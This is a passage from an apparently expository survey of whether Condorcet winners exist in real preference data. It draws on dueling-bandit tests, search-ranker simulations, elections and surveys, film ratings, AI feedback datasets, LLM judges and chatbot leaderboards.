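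Suppose A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each with 55% of 100 votes. The usual 95% interval for each winning share runs from about 45% to 65%, so the data are compatible with a cycle, a Condorcet winner, or three equal options. If each winning share were 65%, the cycle would be convincing, because all three intervals would lie above 50% even after a correction for testing three pairs at once. These calculations assume that the votes are independent, and 100 votes from five annotators contain less information about the wider population than 100 votes from 100 annotators.

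The number of votes needed to settle a contest grows with the inverse square of the margin, so one near-tie in the winner's row can require more votes than all the other contests combined. We can avoid this by ruling out the other options instead, as in *The Sampling Complexity of Condorcet Winner Identification in Dueling Bandits*, but only if we already know that there is a winner. If the win probability is exactly one half, no number of votes will settle the contest.

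### Testing while collecting comparisons

An algorithm that assumes a Condorcet winner exists may return one even when there is none. Haddenhorst, Bengs and colleagues (2021), in *Testification of Condorcet Winners in Dueling Bandits*, designed a test that either identifies the winner or finds that there is none, and stops as soon as it has enough evidence. The test assumes that every pairwise probability differs from one half by more than a margin h, which the user chooses.

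The test compares a pair repeatedly until one option is far enough ahead. Its confidence bound looks complicated, but it amounts to waiting until one option's wins exceed the other's by more than

ln[(1 − ε)/ε] / ln[(1/2 + h)/(1/2 − h)],

rounded up, where ε is the error allowed for each pair. With ten options, an overall error rate of 5% and h = 0.1, one option has to get 15 wins ahead. If it wins 60% of the time, its lead grows by 0.2 per comparison on average, so this takes about 75 comparisons. With h = 0.01, the required lead is 134, and a 51–49 contest takes about 6,700 comparisons.

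In this example ε is 0.5%, the overall error rate divided by the number of options. Dividing by 45, the number of pairs, would be safe but stricter than necessary. If there is a winner, the test can go wrong only by misjudging one of the winner's nine contests. If there is no winner, the test can name an option only by misjudging a contest that the option really loses, and counting one such contest for each option gives ten.

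The test can also avoid settling every pair by starting with a knockout tournament, which leaves one unbeaten option after nine contests. That option has already faced at least three of the others, so it has at most six left to face. If it beats them all, it is the Condorcet winner. If it loses to any of them, there is no Condorcet winner, because every other option has already lost once. This takes at most 15 contests instead of 45. The whole test needs about 1,100 comparisons if every contest is 60–40, and about 100,000 if every contest is 51–49 and h is 0.01.

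Haddenhorst and colleagues prove that no test can improve on theirs in the worst case by more than a logarithmic factor. In simulations with five options and the same number of comparisons, their test was right more often than a method that first found a candidate and then verified it. But if a contest is closer than h, the test may get it wrong more often than the stated error rate, and for a near-tie it is little better than chance.

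The test can also run in the background while another algorithm chooses the comparisons. Haddenhorst and colleagues tried this with RUCB on 13 options that had no Condorcet winner. When the test detected that there was no winner, the system switched to an algorithm that looks for Copeland winners. RUCB alone kept accumulating regret at a steady rate, but the combined system's regret was only a roughly constant amount higher than that of the Copeland algorithm used from the start.

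*On testing transitivity in online preference learning* (Haddenhorst, Bengs and Hüllermeier, 2021) shows that the number of comparisons needed to test for cycles of any kind has to grow with the square of the number of options, while the number needed to test for a Condorcet winner grows only slightly faster than the number of options. If ten options have a consistent majority order, reversing any contest between options that aren't neighbours in that order creates a cycle, so a test has to check 36 of the 45 contests to rule out cycles.

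They also prove that no test for strong stochastic transitivity needs only a finite expected number of comparisons in the worst case. If a beats b, b beats c and a beats c, each with probability 0.7, strong transitivity just holds. It fails if the last probability is 0.6999, and the difference can be made as small as we like. An algorithm that relies on strong transitivity therefore makes an assumption that we can sometimes refute with data but can't always confirm.

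## Do search, survey and election data contain Condorcet winners?

When people rank candidates, parties or films in elections and surveys, there is nearly always a Condorcet winner. Researchers who want to show that one can be missing in practice usually cite a single search dataset, Microsoft's MSLR-WEB10k.

MSLR-WEB10k contains web searches, documents that each search could return, and human judges' ratings of how relevant each document is. Each document also has 136 numerical features, such as PageRank, a score based on which other pages link to it. The dataset contains no comparisons between options, so researchers create them by treating each feature as a ranker that sorts documents by that feature alone, then using the relevance ratings to simulate contests between rankers. The 136 rankers are the options, and the "best option" is the most useful single feature.

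### A result that depends on the simulated user

To simulate a contest between two rankers, Zoghi and colleagues drew a search at random, mixed the two rankers' results into one list, generated clicks from a model of how users behave, and used the clicks to pick the winner. They repeated this 400,000 times for each of the 9,180 pairs. The standard error of each estimated win probability is therefore below 0.0008, so chance could reverse only the closest contests.

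Zoghi and colleagues found that the full set of 136 rankers had a Condorcet winner under two of the field's three standard click models, the perfect and the navigational, but not under the informational model. The perfect model describes an idealised user whose clicks closely follow the relevance labels. The navigational model describes someone looking for one particular page. The informational model describes someone researching several sides of a topic, who often keeps reading even after finding a highly relevant document.

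They used the informational matrix for the rest of their analysis, and the five rankers on which RUCB failed came from it. They drew 10,000 random subsets of each size from 1 to 136 to find out how often a smaller problem would have a Condorcet winner. The share with a Condorcet winner fell rapidly as the subsets grew.

The share of subsets with a Condorcet winner had to fall as the subsets grew, because two rankers always have a winner (unless they tie exactly) and the full set has none. The speed of the fall is more informative. Suppose the only cycle were among the top three rankers, with each of them beating all the others. Then 88% of random subsets of 68 rankers would still have a Condorcet winner, because they would be missing at least one of the three. A rapid fall therefore suggests that cycles are common among the rankers. But the subsets all come from one matrix and overlap heavily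 (two random subsets of 100 share about 74 rankers), so they are weak evidence about other search data.

Zoghi and colleagues suggest that informational users produce more cycles because they look further down the list. They compare this to non-transitive dice, where each die beats the next more often than not and the last beats the first. Each search is like a roll of the dice, and a ranker can narrowly beat a rival on most searches while doing very badly on the rest. The three policies in the earlier reinforcement-learning example work the same way. This explanation is plausible, but they present it only as a hypothesis.

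When there was no Condorcet winner, the Copeland winners, which are the rankers that beat the most others, generally lost only a few contests.

### A second way of comparing the rankers

Jamieson and colleagues compared the rankers without simulating clicks. They drew two documents at random and checked whether each ranker put them in the order given by the relevance labels. If only one ranker did, it won, and otherwise a coin flip decided. MSLR-WEB10k again had no Condorcet winner. MQ2008, a smaller Microsoft dataset with 46 features, had one, but that winner ranked only second by Borda score.

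These results are puzzling, because the rule shouldn't produce either of them if every ranker puts every pair of documents in a definite order. Let a(i) be the share of document pairs that ranker i orders correctly. Pairs that both rankers get right, or both get wrong, lead to a fair coin flip and give neither an advantage. This leaves the pairs that only one of them gets right, so

P(i,j) = 1/2 + [a(i) − a(j)] / 2.

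The most accurate ranker would then beat all the others and have the highest Borda score. The formula also implies that one ranker's advantage over another is the same whichever third ranker they are both compared with. But Jamieson and colleagues found that comparisons with a few rankers accounted for much of the difference between the best ranker and the others.

Ties are one possible explanation. A feature can have the same value for two documents, and cycles become possible if a tie counts as better than the wrong order but worse than the right one. For example, with three equally common document pairs, ranker A could be right on the first, tied on the second and wrong on the third; B could be wrong, right and tied; and C could be tied, wrong and right. B then beats A, C beats B and A beats C, each on two of the three pairs. Sampling error could also affect contests between nearly equal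 rankers. Jamieson and colleagues dropped one ranker from their MSLR-WEB10k experiments partly because its Borda score was so close to the highest.

### How the result became a general claim

Later papers often leave out how the comparisons were made. *Adversarial Multi-dueling Bandits* (Gajane, 2024) cites "widely used datasets like MSLR-WEB10k" as examples where a Condorcet winner may not exist, and Akash and colleagues state that MSLR-WEB10k doesn't have one. Both papers cite Jamieson and colleagues, whose method doesn't involve clicks, so neither misreports the finding. But the result depends on how researchers turn the relevance labels into contests, and under two of the three click models the dataset does have a Condorcet winner.

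*Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues, 2015) claims more broadly that problems without Condorcet winners "arise regularly in practice". It cites an earlier paper on search rankers by its co-author Zoghi. That paper shows that such problems occur in search evaluation, at least in simulation, but not how common they are elsewhere.

### How often different definitions pick the same ranker

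Zoghi and colleagues also used their sampled matrices to check how often four definitions of the best option agreed: the Copeland, Borda, von Neumann and "random walk" winners. The last is the option that a random walk visits most often if it tends to move toward options that beat the current one.

| Pair of definitions | Share of matrices in which they overlapped |
|---|---|
| Copeland and von Neumann | 99.94% |
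| Borda and random walk | 94.81% |
| Von Neumann and random walk | 82.11% |
| Von Neumann and Borda | 77.66% |
| Copeland and random walk | 56.15% |
| Copeland and Borda | 51.49% |

The Copeland and Borda definitions agree only about half the time for these rankers, so the choice between them matters a lot. The sample also includes matrices without a Condorcet winner, so the 51.49% agreement rate isn't the chance that the Borda winner is the Condorcet winner when there is one.

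The figures for the von Neumann winner are higher partly because it is a random choice among rankers. Zoghi and colleagues counted an overlap if another definition picked any ranker that had a positive probability of being chosen. If there is no Condorcet winner and no exact tie, at least three rankers have a positive probability, which makes an overlap more likely.

### Ranked-choice elections

Political elections almost always have a Condorcet winner. In *BallotRank*, Todd and Volić (2026) checked more than 1,900 real elections in which voters ranked the candidates, and 22,309 polls from CIVS, an online voting service.

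| Source | Elections or polls | Average options | Average voters | Share with a Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 538 | 5 | 70,794 | 99.6% |
| Scottish councils | 1,070 | 7 | 5,125 | 98.7% |
| Australia | 328 | 6 | 48,475 | 100% |
| CIVS polls | 22,309 | 9 | 33 | 73.6% |

(The averages for CIVS cover only the polls that had a Condorcet winner. The American figures include 28 elections for officers of the American Psychological Association.)

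If voters ranked seven candidates at random, about 63% of large elections would have a Condorcet winner. The Scottish figure of 98.7% is far higher, so voters' rankings must have a lot in common.

Both American exceptions were close. In a 2021 Minneapolis city council election, Yusra Arab beat Cam Gordon by 225 votes, Gordon beat Robin Wonsley Worlobah by 73, and Worlobah beat Arab by 15. All three beat the other two candidates. If eight voters who preferred Worlobah to Arab had switched those two on their ballots, Arab would have been the Condorcet winner. In a 2022 Oakland school board election, Mike Hutchinson beat Nick Resnick by 299 votes, Resnick beat Pecolia Manigo by 557, and Manigo beat Hutchinson by 46. Hutchinson would have been the Condorcet winner if 24 voters who preferred Manigo to him had switched the two.

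By contrast, more than a quarter of the CIVS polls have no Condorcet winner. They tend to have more options than political elections and far fewer voters, which makes chance cycles and exact ties more likely. CIVS users can also vote on anything, so there may be no equivalent of the left–right divide that helps organise voters' opinions in politics.

### Surveys of voters in 59 countries

Most countries don't use ranked ballots in national elections, but surveys can show how voters would have ranked the parties. *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox* (Barbaro and Kurella, 2025) uses post-election surveys covering 212 parliamentary and 41 presidential elections, with about 1,730 respondents each. Respondents rated up to nine parties or candidates on an 11-point scale from dislike to like, and the paper converts these ratings into rankings.

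Only one of the elections examined had a cycle that left no Condorcet winner, the 2011 presidential election in Peru. Reweighting the survey to correct for under-represented groups of voters removed that cycle. Of all the groups of three parties or candidates, only 0.06% formed a cycle.

To check whether sampling error could have hidden cycles, 10,000 new samples were drawn with replacement from each survey's respondents. In 198 of the 212 parliamentary elections, none of the new samples contained a cycle that left no Condorcet winner. Many contests were close, but reversing a close result usually changes the Condorcet winner without creating a cycle.

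Among 938 respondents surveyed about the 2017 Dutch election, the centre-left party D66 beat the conservative VVD by 342 to 327, and the VVD beat the green party GroenLinks by 376 to 368. D66 also beat GroenLinks, so it was the Condorcet winner among the three. If only the result between D66 and the VVD were reversed, the VVD would be the Condorcet winner. A cycle would arise if the VVD's results against D66 and GroenLinks were both reversed, or if only the result between D66 and GroenLinks were reversed. Extra voters who ranked GroenLinks first, the VVD second and D66 last would do the most to produce the first of these cycles, but only 50 respondents had that ranking.

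Voters' preferences also mostly followed the left–right scale. Respondents gave lower ratings to parties further from their own position, and they were less likely to put a centrist party last than a party on either side of it. In the Dutch example, about 80% of respondents had single-peaked preferences over the three parties. Black's guarantee requires all respondents to have such preferences, but even 80% makes cycles much less likely.

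Barbaro and Kurella mention one apparently conflicting result in their literature review. Desai and Kalandrakis (2025) studied 196 parliamentary elections and found that the vast majority had no strict Condorcet winner, but that every election had at least one party that no other party beat. When there is no strict winner, such a party must tie with at least one rival, so the disagreement is mainly about ties. Neither study suggests that cycles often leave voters without an unbeaten party.

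Borda and Condorcet winners also coincided much more often than in the search data. Barbaro and Kurella found that 93.4% of Borda winners were Condorcet winners too.

### Films, music and sushi

Cycles are also rare in film ratings, even though people's tastes in films don't follow a left–right scale. In *An Empirical Study of Voting Rules and Manipulation with Large Datasets*, Mattei, Forshee and Goldsmith used about 100 million film ratings released by Netflix. They treated every user who had given three films three different ratings as a voter who ranked those films, and kept each group of three films with at least 350 such voters. This produced 14 million three-film elections, and a similar method produced 11 million with four films.

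In the ten samples of four-film elections that Mattei and colleagues studied, at most 0.11% of elections had a cycle containing all four films, and less than 0.4% had a cycle of any type. With completely random rankings and very many voters, 17.5% of four-option elections would have no Condorcet winner. Mattei and colleagues say that more than 80% of their elections had a Condorcet winner, which seems a very cautious lower bound given how rare the cycles were.

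They point out that their selection method could have raised the share of elections with a winner. It excludes anyone who gave two of the films the same rating, so a voter in a four-film election must have used four of the five possible ratings. This leaves out people who find the films about equally good, whose choices might have been less predictable if they had been forced to choose.

The Netflix data also show that cycles can be rare even when preferences aren't single-peaked. Fewer than 0.05% of the three-film elections were single-peaked or met the similar conditions that Mattei and colleagues tested. A more likely explanation is that many viewers agree on which films are better.

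Music ratings give a similar result. In *The Random Pairs Voting Rule*, Hansen built elections between seven musical artists from Yahoo! users' ratings, and all but a few had a single Condorcet winner.

PrefLib, a public library of preference data, includes rankings of films and types of sushi, Formula 1 results and real elections. *k-Majority Digraphs and the Hardness of Voting* (2017) examined 354 PrefLib datasets in which no pair of options tied, with between 4 and 44,000 voters each. In at least 294 of them, or 83%, the majority relation had no cycles, so each had a Condorcet winner. The share with a winner could be higher, since some of the other datasets may have one despite a cycle.

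However, many of these datasets have only three or four options. According to *Parliamentary Voting Procedures* (2015), PrefLib had 314 datasets with complete rankings at the time, of which 100 had three options and 108 had four. Most of these 208 come from PrefLib's *Netflix Prize Data (00004)*, which consists of about 200 random three- and four-film elections from the Netflix study. Random rankings would produce a Condorcet winner in 91% of three-option elections with many voters and 82.5% of four-option ones, so a figure of "at least 83%" for the whole collection isn't strong evidence that people agree. The collection also isn't fully independent support for the Netflix result.

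*How Likely Are Large Elections Tied?* (2020) found a tie for first place under the Borda count in 1.6% of 307 PrefLib elections, the lowest rate among the nine voting rules it tested.

Gehrlein and Lepelley reviewed 37 empirical studies from 1955 to 2009 and concluded that Condorcet's paradox, in which majority preferences form a cycle, can occur but is probably not widespread (cited in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*).

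### When the voters aren't people

A "vote" can also be a ranking by some measurement, such as cities ranked by cost of living. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (Boehmer and Schaar, 2022) gathers such rankings from sport, music charts, universities, countries and cities. Each vote ranks the options by a different criterion in some datasets and at a different time in others, such as one week of a tennis season.

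Boehmer and Schaar compared the datasets by drawing 500 samples from each, with 15 options and 30 votes per sample. Overall, 86% of the samples had a Condorcet winner. In the datasets whose votes were most alike, about 96% did.

City rankings were at the other extreme, with a Condorcet winner in only 37% of samples. The votes in this dataset rank 216 cities by 12 measures of quality of life, and a city that does well on one measure may do badly on another. For comparison, random rankings of 15 options would produce a Condorcet winner about 39% of the time with very many voters. Another 28% of the city samples had an unbeaten option that tied with at least one other. Such ties are fairly common because each sample has an even number of votes (30).

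Where a Condorcet winner existed, the Borda count picked it 88% of the time overall. The lowest rate was 77%, in the Formula 1 data.

### Why search data differ from elections

The number of options explains part of the difference. Most of the elections have fewer than ten options, while the full search problem has 136. With random rankings, a set of 50 options would have a Condorcet winner only 16% of the time, so it isn't surprising that a set of 136 has none. The results for smaller subsets are better evidence that the search data contain many cycles.

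Too few votes can help explain why some CIVS polls have no Condorcet winner, but not why winners are missing in Zoghi and colleagues' data, where each pair of rankers was compared 400,000 times. Most of the cycles in their data must therefore come from the simulation itself rather than from sampling error.

A more important difference is that the search contests combine results from many unrelated searches. Each search is in effect a voter, and a feature that counts matching words in a page's title may work well for one search while PageRank works better for another. There is no obvious equivalent of the left–right scale or of a widely admired film that would make the rankings similar across searches. The city data have a similar problem, with measures of quality of life as the voters. Real search engines combine many features, so comparing single features is also somewhat artificial. Contests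 between complete search engines might produce fewer cycles, because one engine could be better than another on most kinds of search.

Neither a ranked ballot nor a set of ratings can record a cycle in one person's preferences. The election, survey and film data therefore show that disagreement between people rarely produces cycles, but they can't show how often individuals contradict themselves. In the simulated search contests, the results of a single search can be inconsistent across pairs of rankers. People who give feedback on AI outputs often judge one pair at a time, so their answers can also contain cycles.

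## What does human and automated feedback on AI outputs show?

Most released feedback datasets can't show whether people's preferences between AI outputs form cycles. To find out whether a group has a Condorcet winner among the responses to a prompt, researchers need at least three responses and several people's judgments of the pairs, but few datasets have both.

### What the main datasets can reveal

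In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) compare three public datasets. HH comes from the AI company Anthropic. PRISM contains conversations between a diverse set of annotators and 21 language models. Zhang, Milli and colleagues collected the third dataset, Community Alignment, in five countries.

| Dataset | Comparisons | Annotators | Responses per choice | Annotators per prompt |
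|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH | 169,352 | 115 | 2 | 1 |
| PRISM | 27,172 | 1,500 | Up to 4 | 1 |
| Community Alignment | 233,319 | 3,603 | 4 | At least 10 on 2,582 prompts |

With only two responses per prompt, as in HH, no cycle is possible and the Condorcet and Borda winners can't differ. A single label doesn't settle which response wins, because if 60% of people prefer response A, a randomly chosen annotator has a 40% chance of picking B.

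PRISM can't show whether a group's preferences form a cycle, because only one person scores each set of responses, and one person's scores can't form a cycle. Combining data across prompts doesn't solve this, since each prompt has its own responses.

Community Alignment comes closer, with at least ten people judging the same four responses on 2,582 prompts, but each person picked only a favourite. Suppose four of ten annotators pick A, three pick B, two pick C and one picks D. If the other six all rank A second, A beats every rival and has the highest Borda score. If they all rank A last, A loses to every rival by six to four and has a below-average Borda score. The recorded choices are the same in both cases. They identify a Condorcet winner only when more than half of the annotators pick the same response.

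The choice of responses can also hide disagreement. Zhang and colleagues sampled sets of four answers to everyday prompts from each of 21 language models and checked which values the answers expressed. On average, 15% of the sets included an answer that reflected traditional values, and 30% included one that emphasised economic and physical security. When they asked a model to write four answers with diverse values, the figures rose to 60% and 53%. They used this second method to build Community Alignment. People with different values have little to disagree about if all four answers express the same ones, so a dataset built by ordinary sampling may contain fewer cycles than a more varied one would.

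### Five designers and four images

Unlike the text datasets, *TASTE*, a dataset of AI-generated graphic designs, includes comparisons of every pair of outputs by the same five people. Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) gave each prompt to four image generators and asked five professional designers to compare the six resulting pairs. The comparisons cover nine criteria, with 80 prompts for each. One panel of five judged the aesthetic criteria, and a second panel judged how well the images matched a written description.

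Zhu and colleagues turned each designer's choices into a ranking and checked whether the five designers' majority preferences contained a cycle. If the designers had ranked the images at random, 21.1% of prompts would have had one.

| Panel | Criterion | Prompts with a cycle | Significantly below 21.1%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetics | Overall preference | 15.0% | No |
| Aesthetics | Mood and tone | 12.5% | No |
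| Aesthetics | Visual hierarchy | 8.7% | Yes |
| Aesthetics | Colour harmony | 13.8% | No |
| Aesthetics | Typography | 7.5% | Yes |
| Descriptions | Overall preference | 15.0% | No |
| Descriptions | Colour accuracy | 11.3% | Yes |
| Descriptions | Spatial accuracy | 15.0% | No |
| Descriptions | Typography | 6.2% | Yes |

All nine cycle rates are below the rate expected from random rankings. Eighty prompts are too few to establish this for every criterion separately. Together, though, the nine criteria produced about 84 cycles in 720 prompts, compared with about 152 expected from random rankings, so the designers clearly shared some preferences.

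These figures count cycles, and a prompt with a cycle can still have a Condorcet winner. With four options and five random rankings, only 13.9% of prompts would lack a Condorcet winner, so about a third of the prompts with a cycle would still have one. Since five strict rankings can't produce a tie between two options, the cycle rate is an upper limit on the share of prompts without a winner. On every criterion, at least 85% of prompts therefore have a Condorcet winner, and on the typography criterion in the descriptions panel, at least 93% do. But random rankings would give 86%, so a rate of 85% would be no better than chance.

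To put the results in context, Zhu and colleagues drew random groups of four items and five raters from three other datasets. The cycle rate was 10.7% for rankings of sushi, 14.6% for MovieLens film ratings and 6.0% for the test portion of HPSv2, a dataset of photo-style AI images in which ten people judged each prompt. (In HPSv2's much larger training portion, only one person judged each pair.)

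The MovieLens figure is far higher than the rate of under 0.4% in the Netflix elections, where each set of four films had hundreds of voters. The two studies used different films and may have handled tied ratings differently, but the size of the gap suggests that many of the cycles in five-person panels come from having so few voters. The same probably applies to the designers, since 46.6% of their contests split three to two and one changed vote would have reversed the result.

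Five votes are also too few to support strong conclusions about designers in general. Even a unanimous vote isn't significant at the 5% level, since five coin flips all land the same way one time in 16. TASTE can therefore show which image a panel prefers, but not whether designers as a whole have a Condorcet winner for a given prompt. With only four outputs per prompt, it can't test Liu and colleagues' prediction that cycles become almost certain as the number of responses grows.

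The low rates don't rule out factions with incompatible tastes, although Zhu and colleagues conclude that they do. If three designers share one ranking and the other two share the opposite one, the majority always agrees with the three, so there is never a cycle. Factions produce cycles only when there are at least three of them and their rankings combine in a particular way, as Ana's, Bob's and Carla's did.

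The released data contain 3,600 sets of six comparisons, with no cycles within any one designer's choices. Random answers would produce a cycle in 62.5% of such sets, and even a careful judge might occasionally slip. The designers kept choosing until their ranking was settled, so the procedure may have removed contradictions before anyone could record them.

### Automated judges that contradict themselves

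Developers now often use a language model instead of human annotators. Because the same model can judge every pair, researchers can measure how often a single judge contradicts itself, without disagreement between people affecting the result.

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested judge models on AlpacaEval, where a judge compares other models' answers to a set of instructions. They took three models at a time and counted the instructions on which the judge's preferences between the three answers were inconsistent. GPT-4-Turbo was inconsistent on 4.0% of instructions when the three models differed clearly in quality and on 8.5% when all three were close. The weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo was inconsistent on 21% to 23% in every case, not far below the 25% that coin flips would give. Both judges date from 2023, and current models may well do better.

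One cause of cyclic preferences is position bias, a tendency to favour whichever answer comes first (or second). A judge that always picks the first answer will prefer A to B, B to C and C to A if the pairs are shown in those orders. Xu and colleagues showed the judge each pair in both orders and averaged the results, which turns pure position bias into a tie. For the stronger judge, this worked better than randomising the order, but some inconsistency remained. *ELSPR* (2025) reports that trying six different prompt templates brought only limited improvement.

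Newer models still show position bias. Zhu and colleagues asked six recent open models to judge each pair of images in TASTE twice, with the order swapped the second time. The models chose the same position both times, and therefore a different image, for 44% to 87% of pairs, depending on the model. They agreed with the majority of designers only 51% to 54% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. For graphic design, an automated judge's winner is therefore poor evidence of what designers prefer.

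The contradictions on single instructions mostly disappeared when Xu and colleagues compared models by averaging over all the instructions. The twenty models form 1,140 groups of three, and GPT-4-Turbo's average preferences had no cycle in any of them. So, barring an exact tie at the top, this judge had a Condorcet winner among the models. A few cycles did appear when Xu and colleagues randomised the order and asked the judge only once per pair.

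Even without cycles, the margins were irregular enough to affect rankings. AlpacaEval normally ranks models by how often they beat one fixed baseline, and Xu and colleagues found that changing the baseline changed the ranking. They recommend comparing every pair of models and fitting a Bradley–Terry model to the results, which ranks the models by Borda score, as we saw for RLHF. The new ranking matched human votes on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard slightly better, with a rank correlation of 96.4% instead of 95.0%.

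### Chatbot leaderboards

Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena, collects far more human votes per option than the training datasets do, because its options are models rather than individual responses. A user sees answers from two models and votes for the better one or declares a tie. The site then fits a Bradley–Terry model to the votes (*The Leaderboard Illusion*, 2025).

Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, analysed recent LMArena votes without assuming that the models have hidden scores. They computed the maximal lottery, the random choice among models that no model beats on average. The lottery put all its probability on Gemini 2.5 Pro, so no other model beat it in the pooled votes. A cycle among the top models would have split the probability between them. The result doesn't quite prove that Gemini 2.5 Pro is a strict Condorcet winner,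 because the calculation treats two models that nobody compared as tied.

The paper's introduction cites "significant evidence that preferences are often non-transitive" for language models, but its own result on this leaderboard suggests otherwise, at least for the top-ranked models. The cycle of three models it describes among Spanish speakers is an invented example. Cycles among lower-ranked models are still possible, since they wouldn't affect the lottery.

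The winner depends on who votes. Khalaf and colleagues grouped the votes by the language of the prompt and calculated how often two randomly drawn groups would disagree about which of two models was better. For the five most divisive pairs of models, the groups would disagree 42% to 47% of the time, mostly because of differences between English and other languages. Gemini 2.0 Flash, for example, did much better against Claude Opus 4 Thinking outside English than it did overall. A pooled Condorcet winner is therefore the winner for one mix of users, and a different mix could have a different winner or none.

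Leaderboard votes also can't separate disagreement between people from differences between prompts. If French speakers prefer one model and English speakers another, the two groups may have different tastes, or the models may be better at different languages. Either could produce a cycle in the pooled votes, as combining unrelated searches did for the search rankers.

*Game Arena* (2026) shows how easily a leaderboard can contain cycles by chance. It ranks eight language models by the results of games they play against each other, without judges. The full dataset has no cycles, but random samples of 1,000 games contained about two on average, compared with 0.05 for samples as large as the full dataset. Someone who saw only 1,000 games could easily have concluded that no consistent ranking existed.

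### Benchmarks with metrics as voters

The most striking recent figure comes from Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, who found cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects of MMLU, a large multiple-choice test for language models. But the "voters" here are measurements, such as accuracy and speed, and each one ranks the models from best to worst. The results for formal logic include this cycle:

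| | Accuracy | Time (seconds) | Output length (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 1.17 |
| Qwen1.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 2.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

Higher accuracy, shorter times and shorter outputs are better. GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. This cycle has the same structure as the example of the judge who compared robots on position, speed and stability. It depends on giving each metric equal weight, however small the difference. GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 by 0.08 seconds and 0.17 bytes, although GPT-4 is far more accurate.

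Gordienko and colleagues looked for cycles across many combinations of metrics and counted a subject as having cycles if they found even one. The benchmark covers 23 models, which form 1,771 groups of three. If three metrics ranked these models at random, about one group in 18 would form a cycle, or nearly 100 per subject. The study found at least one cycle in most subjects, but this could happen even if cycles were far rarer than under random rankings. It also doesn't show that any subject lacked a Condorcet winner.

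However, the same paper found that in 1,426 (41%) of the 3,486 combinations of models and metrics it tested, the metrics' rankings were single-peaked in all 57 subjects, which rules out majority cycles.

A smaller test found no cycles. In *Measurement Risk in Supervised Financial NLP*, Chang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had four language models classify 253 answers that Japanese companies gave to investors by how firmly the company committed itself. They treated each of 45 evaluation settings as a voter, combining five sets of instructions, three levels of randomness and three ways of scoring. Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat each of the other three models in at least 67% of the settings, so it was the Condorcet winner.

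This is weak evidence that winners are common, since random rankings of four options also usually produce one. The 45 settings aren't independent either, because they all use the same 253 answers and the three scoring methods use the same classifications. In the main setting, the other three models were too close in accuracy to tell apart, and even Claude's lead was not significant after correcting for six pairwise comparisons.

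Neither study provides much evidence about human feedback. A company choosing a model might care about accuracy, speed and length, but it would probably weigh them against each other instead of counting each as a vote.

### Cycles built for an experiment

Researchers who design methods for cyclic preferences need data that contains cycles, and they often create it themselves. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) state in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* that human preferences often form cycles, and they propose a reward model that can represent them. The model gives each response an ordinary reward and adds a term for each pair of responses, which allows it to favour A over B, B over C and C over A.

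To test whether their new model could learn cycles, Huang and colleagues constructed preference data from UltraFeedback, a collection of responses that GPT-4 had scored on attributes such as honesty and helpfulness. The results are easy to arrange in a cycle if a different attribute decides each comparison. The new model learned such data faster and more accurately than an earlier model for cyclic preferences. This shows that the method works when cycles are present, but not that people's preferences contain them. Huang and colleagues cite earlier work for that claim, including psychological experiments from 1969.

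The new model also outperformed a Bradley–Terry model on RewardBench 2, an existing test of reward models, by 1.23 percentage points with one small base model. This isn't clear evidence of cycles either, because the extra term makes the model more flexible, so it can also fit irregular margins between responses that have a consistent order. Huang and colleagues highlight its performance on questions with several equally good answers, which involve ties rather than cycles.

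Ma and colleagues used a similar approach to test their method for choosing between AI systems. They compared ten language models on 8,742 prompts, but sampled the preferences from three automated judges, each with a consistent ranking, so any cycles come from combining the three. Cycles can realistically arise this way, but the researchers chose the number of judges and how they differed, so we can't infer from the data how common cycles are among people.

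### Do labels record stable preferences?

All these measurements assume that a label records a preference, but Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that it often doesn't. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people will answer questions they have no opinion on, and small changes in wording can change the answers. If annotators do the same, a dataset might have a Condorcet winner that reflects the wording of the task more than what anyone values.

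Ghafouri and colleagues looked for annotators who had scored the same or very similar content more than once. In PRISM, 136 of 683 such pairs of scores (20%) differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One annotator scored a chatbot's routine greeting in reply to "Hello" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100.

The same study also covers PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful prompts are. The overall inconsistency rate was 36%, but that includes pairs of prompts that actually differed in harmfulness. For pairs with the same meaning, 29% of the ratings differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30. Removing the least consistent annotators changed whether the majority judged a prompt harmful in 18.6% of cases.

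For comparisons, the usual reply that such errors average out is partly right, because random answers, like the wrong button presses described earlier, don't change which option wins a contest or the order of the Borda scores. But errors that favour particular options, such as longer answers or the one on the left of the screen, don't average out, and more labels just give a more precise estimate of the wrong probability.

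Ghafouri and colleagues say the errors are biased in one direction, because less consistent annotators rated prompts as less harmful (the correlation between inconsistency and average harm rating was −0.65). Part of this correlation could come from the limits of the scale, since someone who scores nearly every prompt between 90 and 100 will have a high average and can't be inconsistent by 15 points.

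Scores can also change when preferences don't. An annotator in a harsher mood may score every response 20 points lower and still prefer the same one. Ghafouri and colleagues measured changes in scores, so their figures don't show how often annotators would reverse a choice between two responses. They accept that preferences are probably stable when one response is clearly better, and their examples of people with no real opinion mostly involve content such as greetings, where it matters little which response wins. Instability is a more serious problem for contested questions. One annotator gave a score of 87 and later 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

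Switching between such standards could also produce a cycle in one person's choices, but most datasets couldn't reveal it. Ghafouri and colleagues chose PRISM and PluriHarms because people rarely judge the same output more than once in the more widely used datasets.

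## Does the Borda winner avoid the problem?

A finite set of options with a complete preference matrix always has a Borda winner, even when it has no Condorcet winner. But real data may still not identify a single best option, because several options may tie for the highest score, some pairs may have no comparisons, and changing the set of rivals can change the winner.

### Ties that chance breaks

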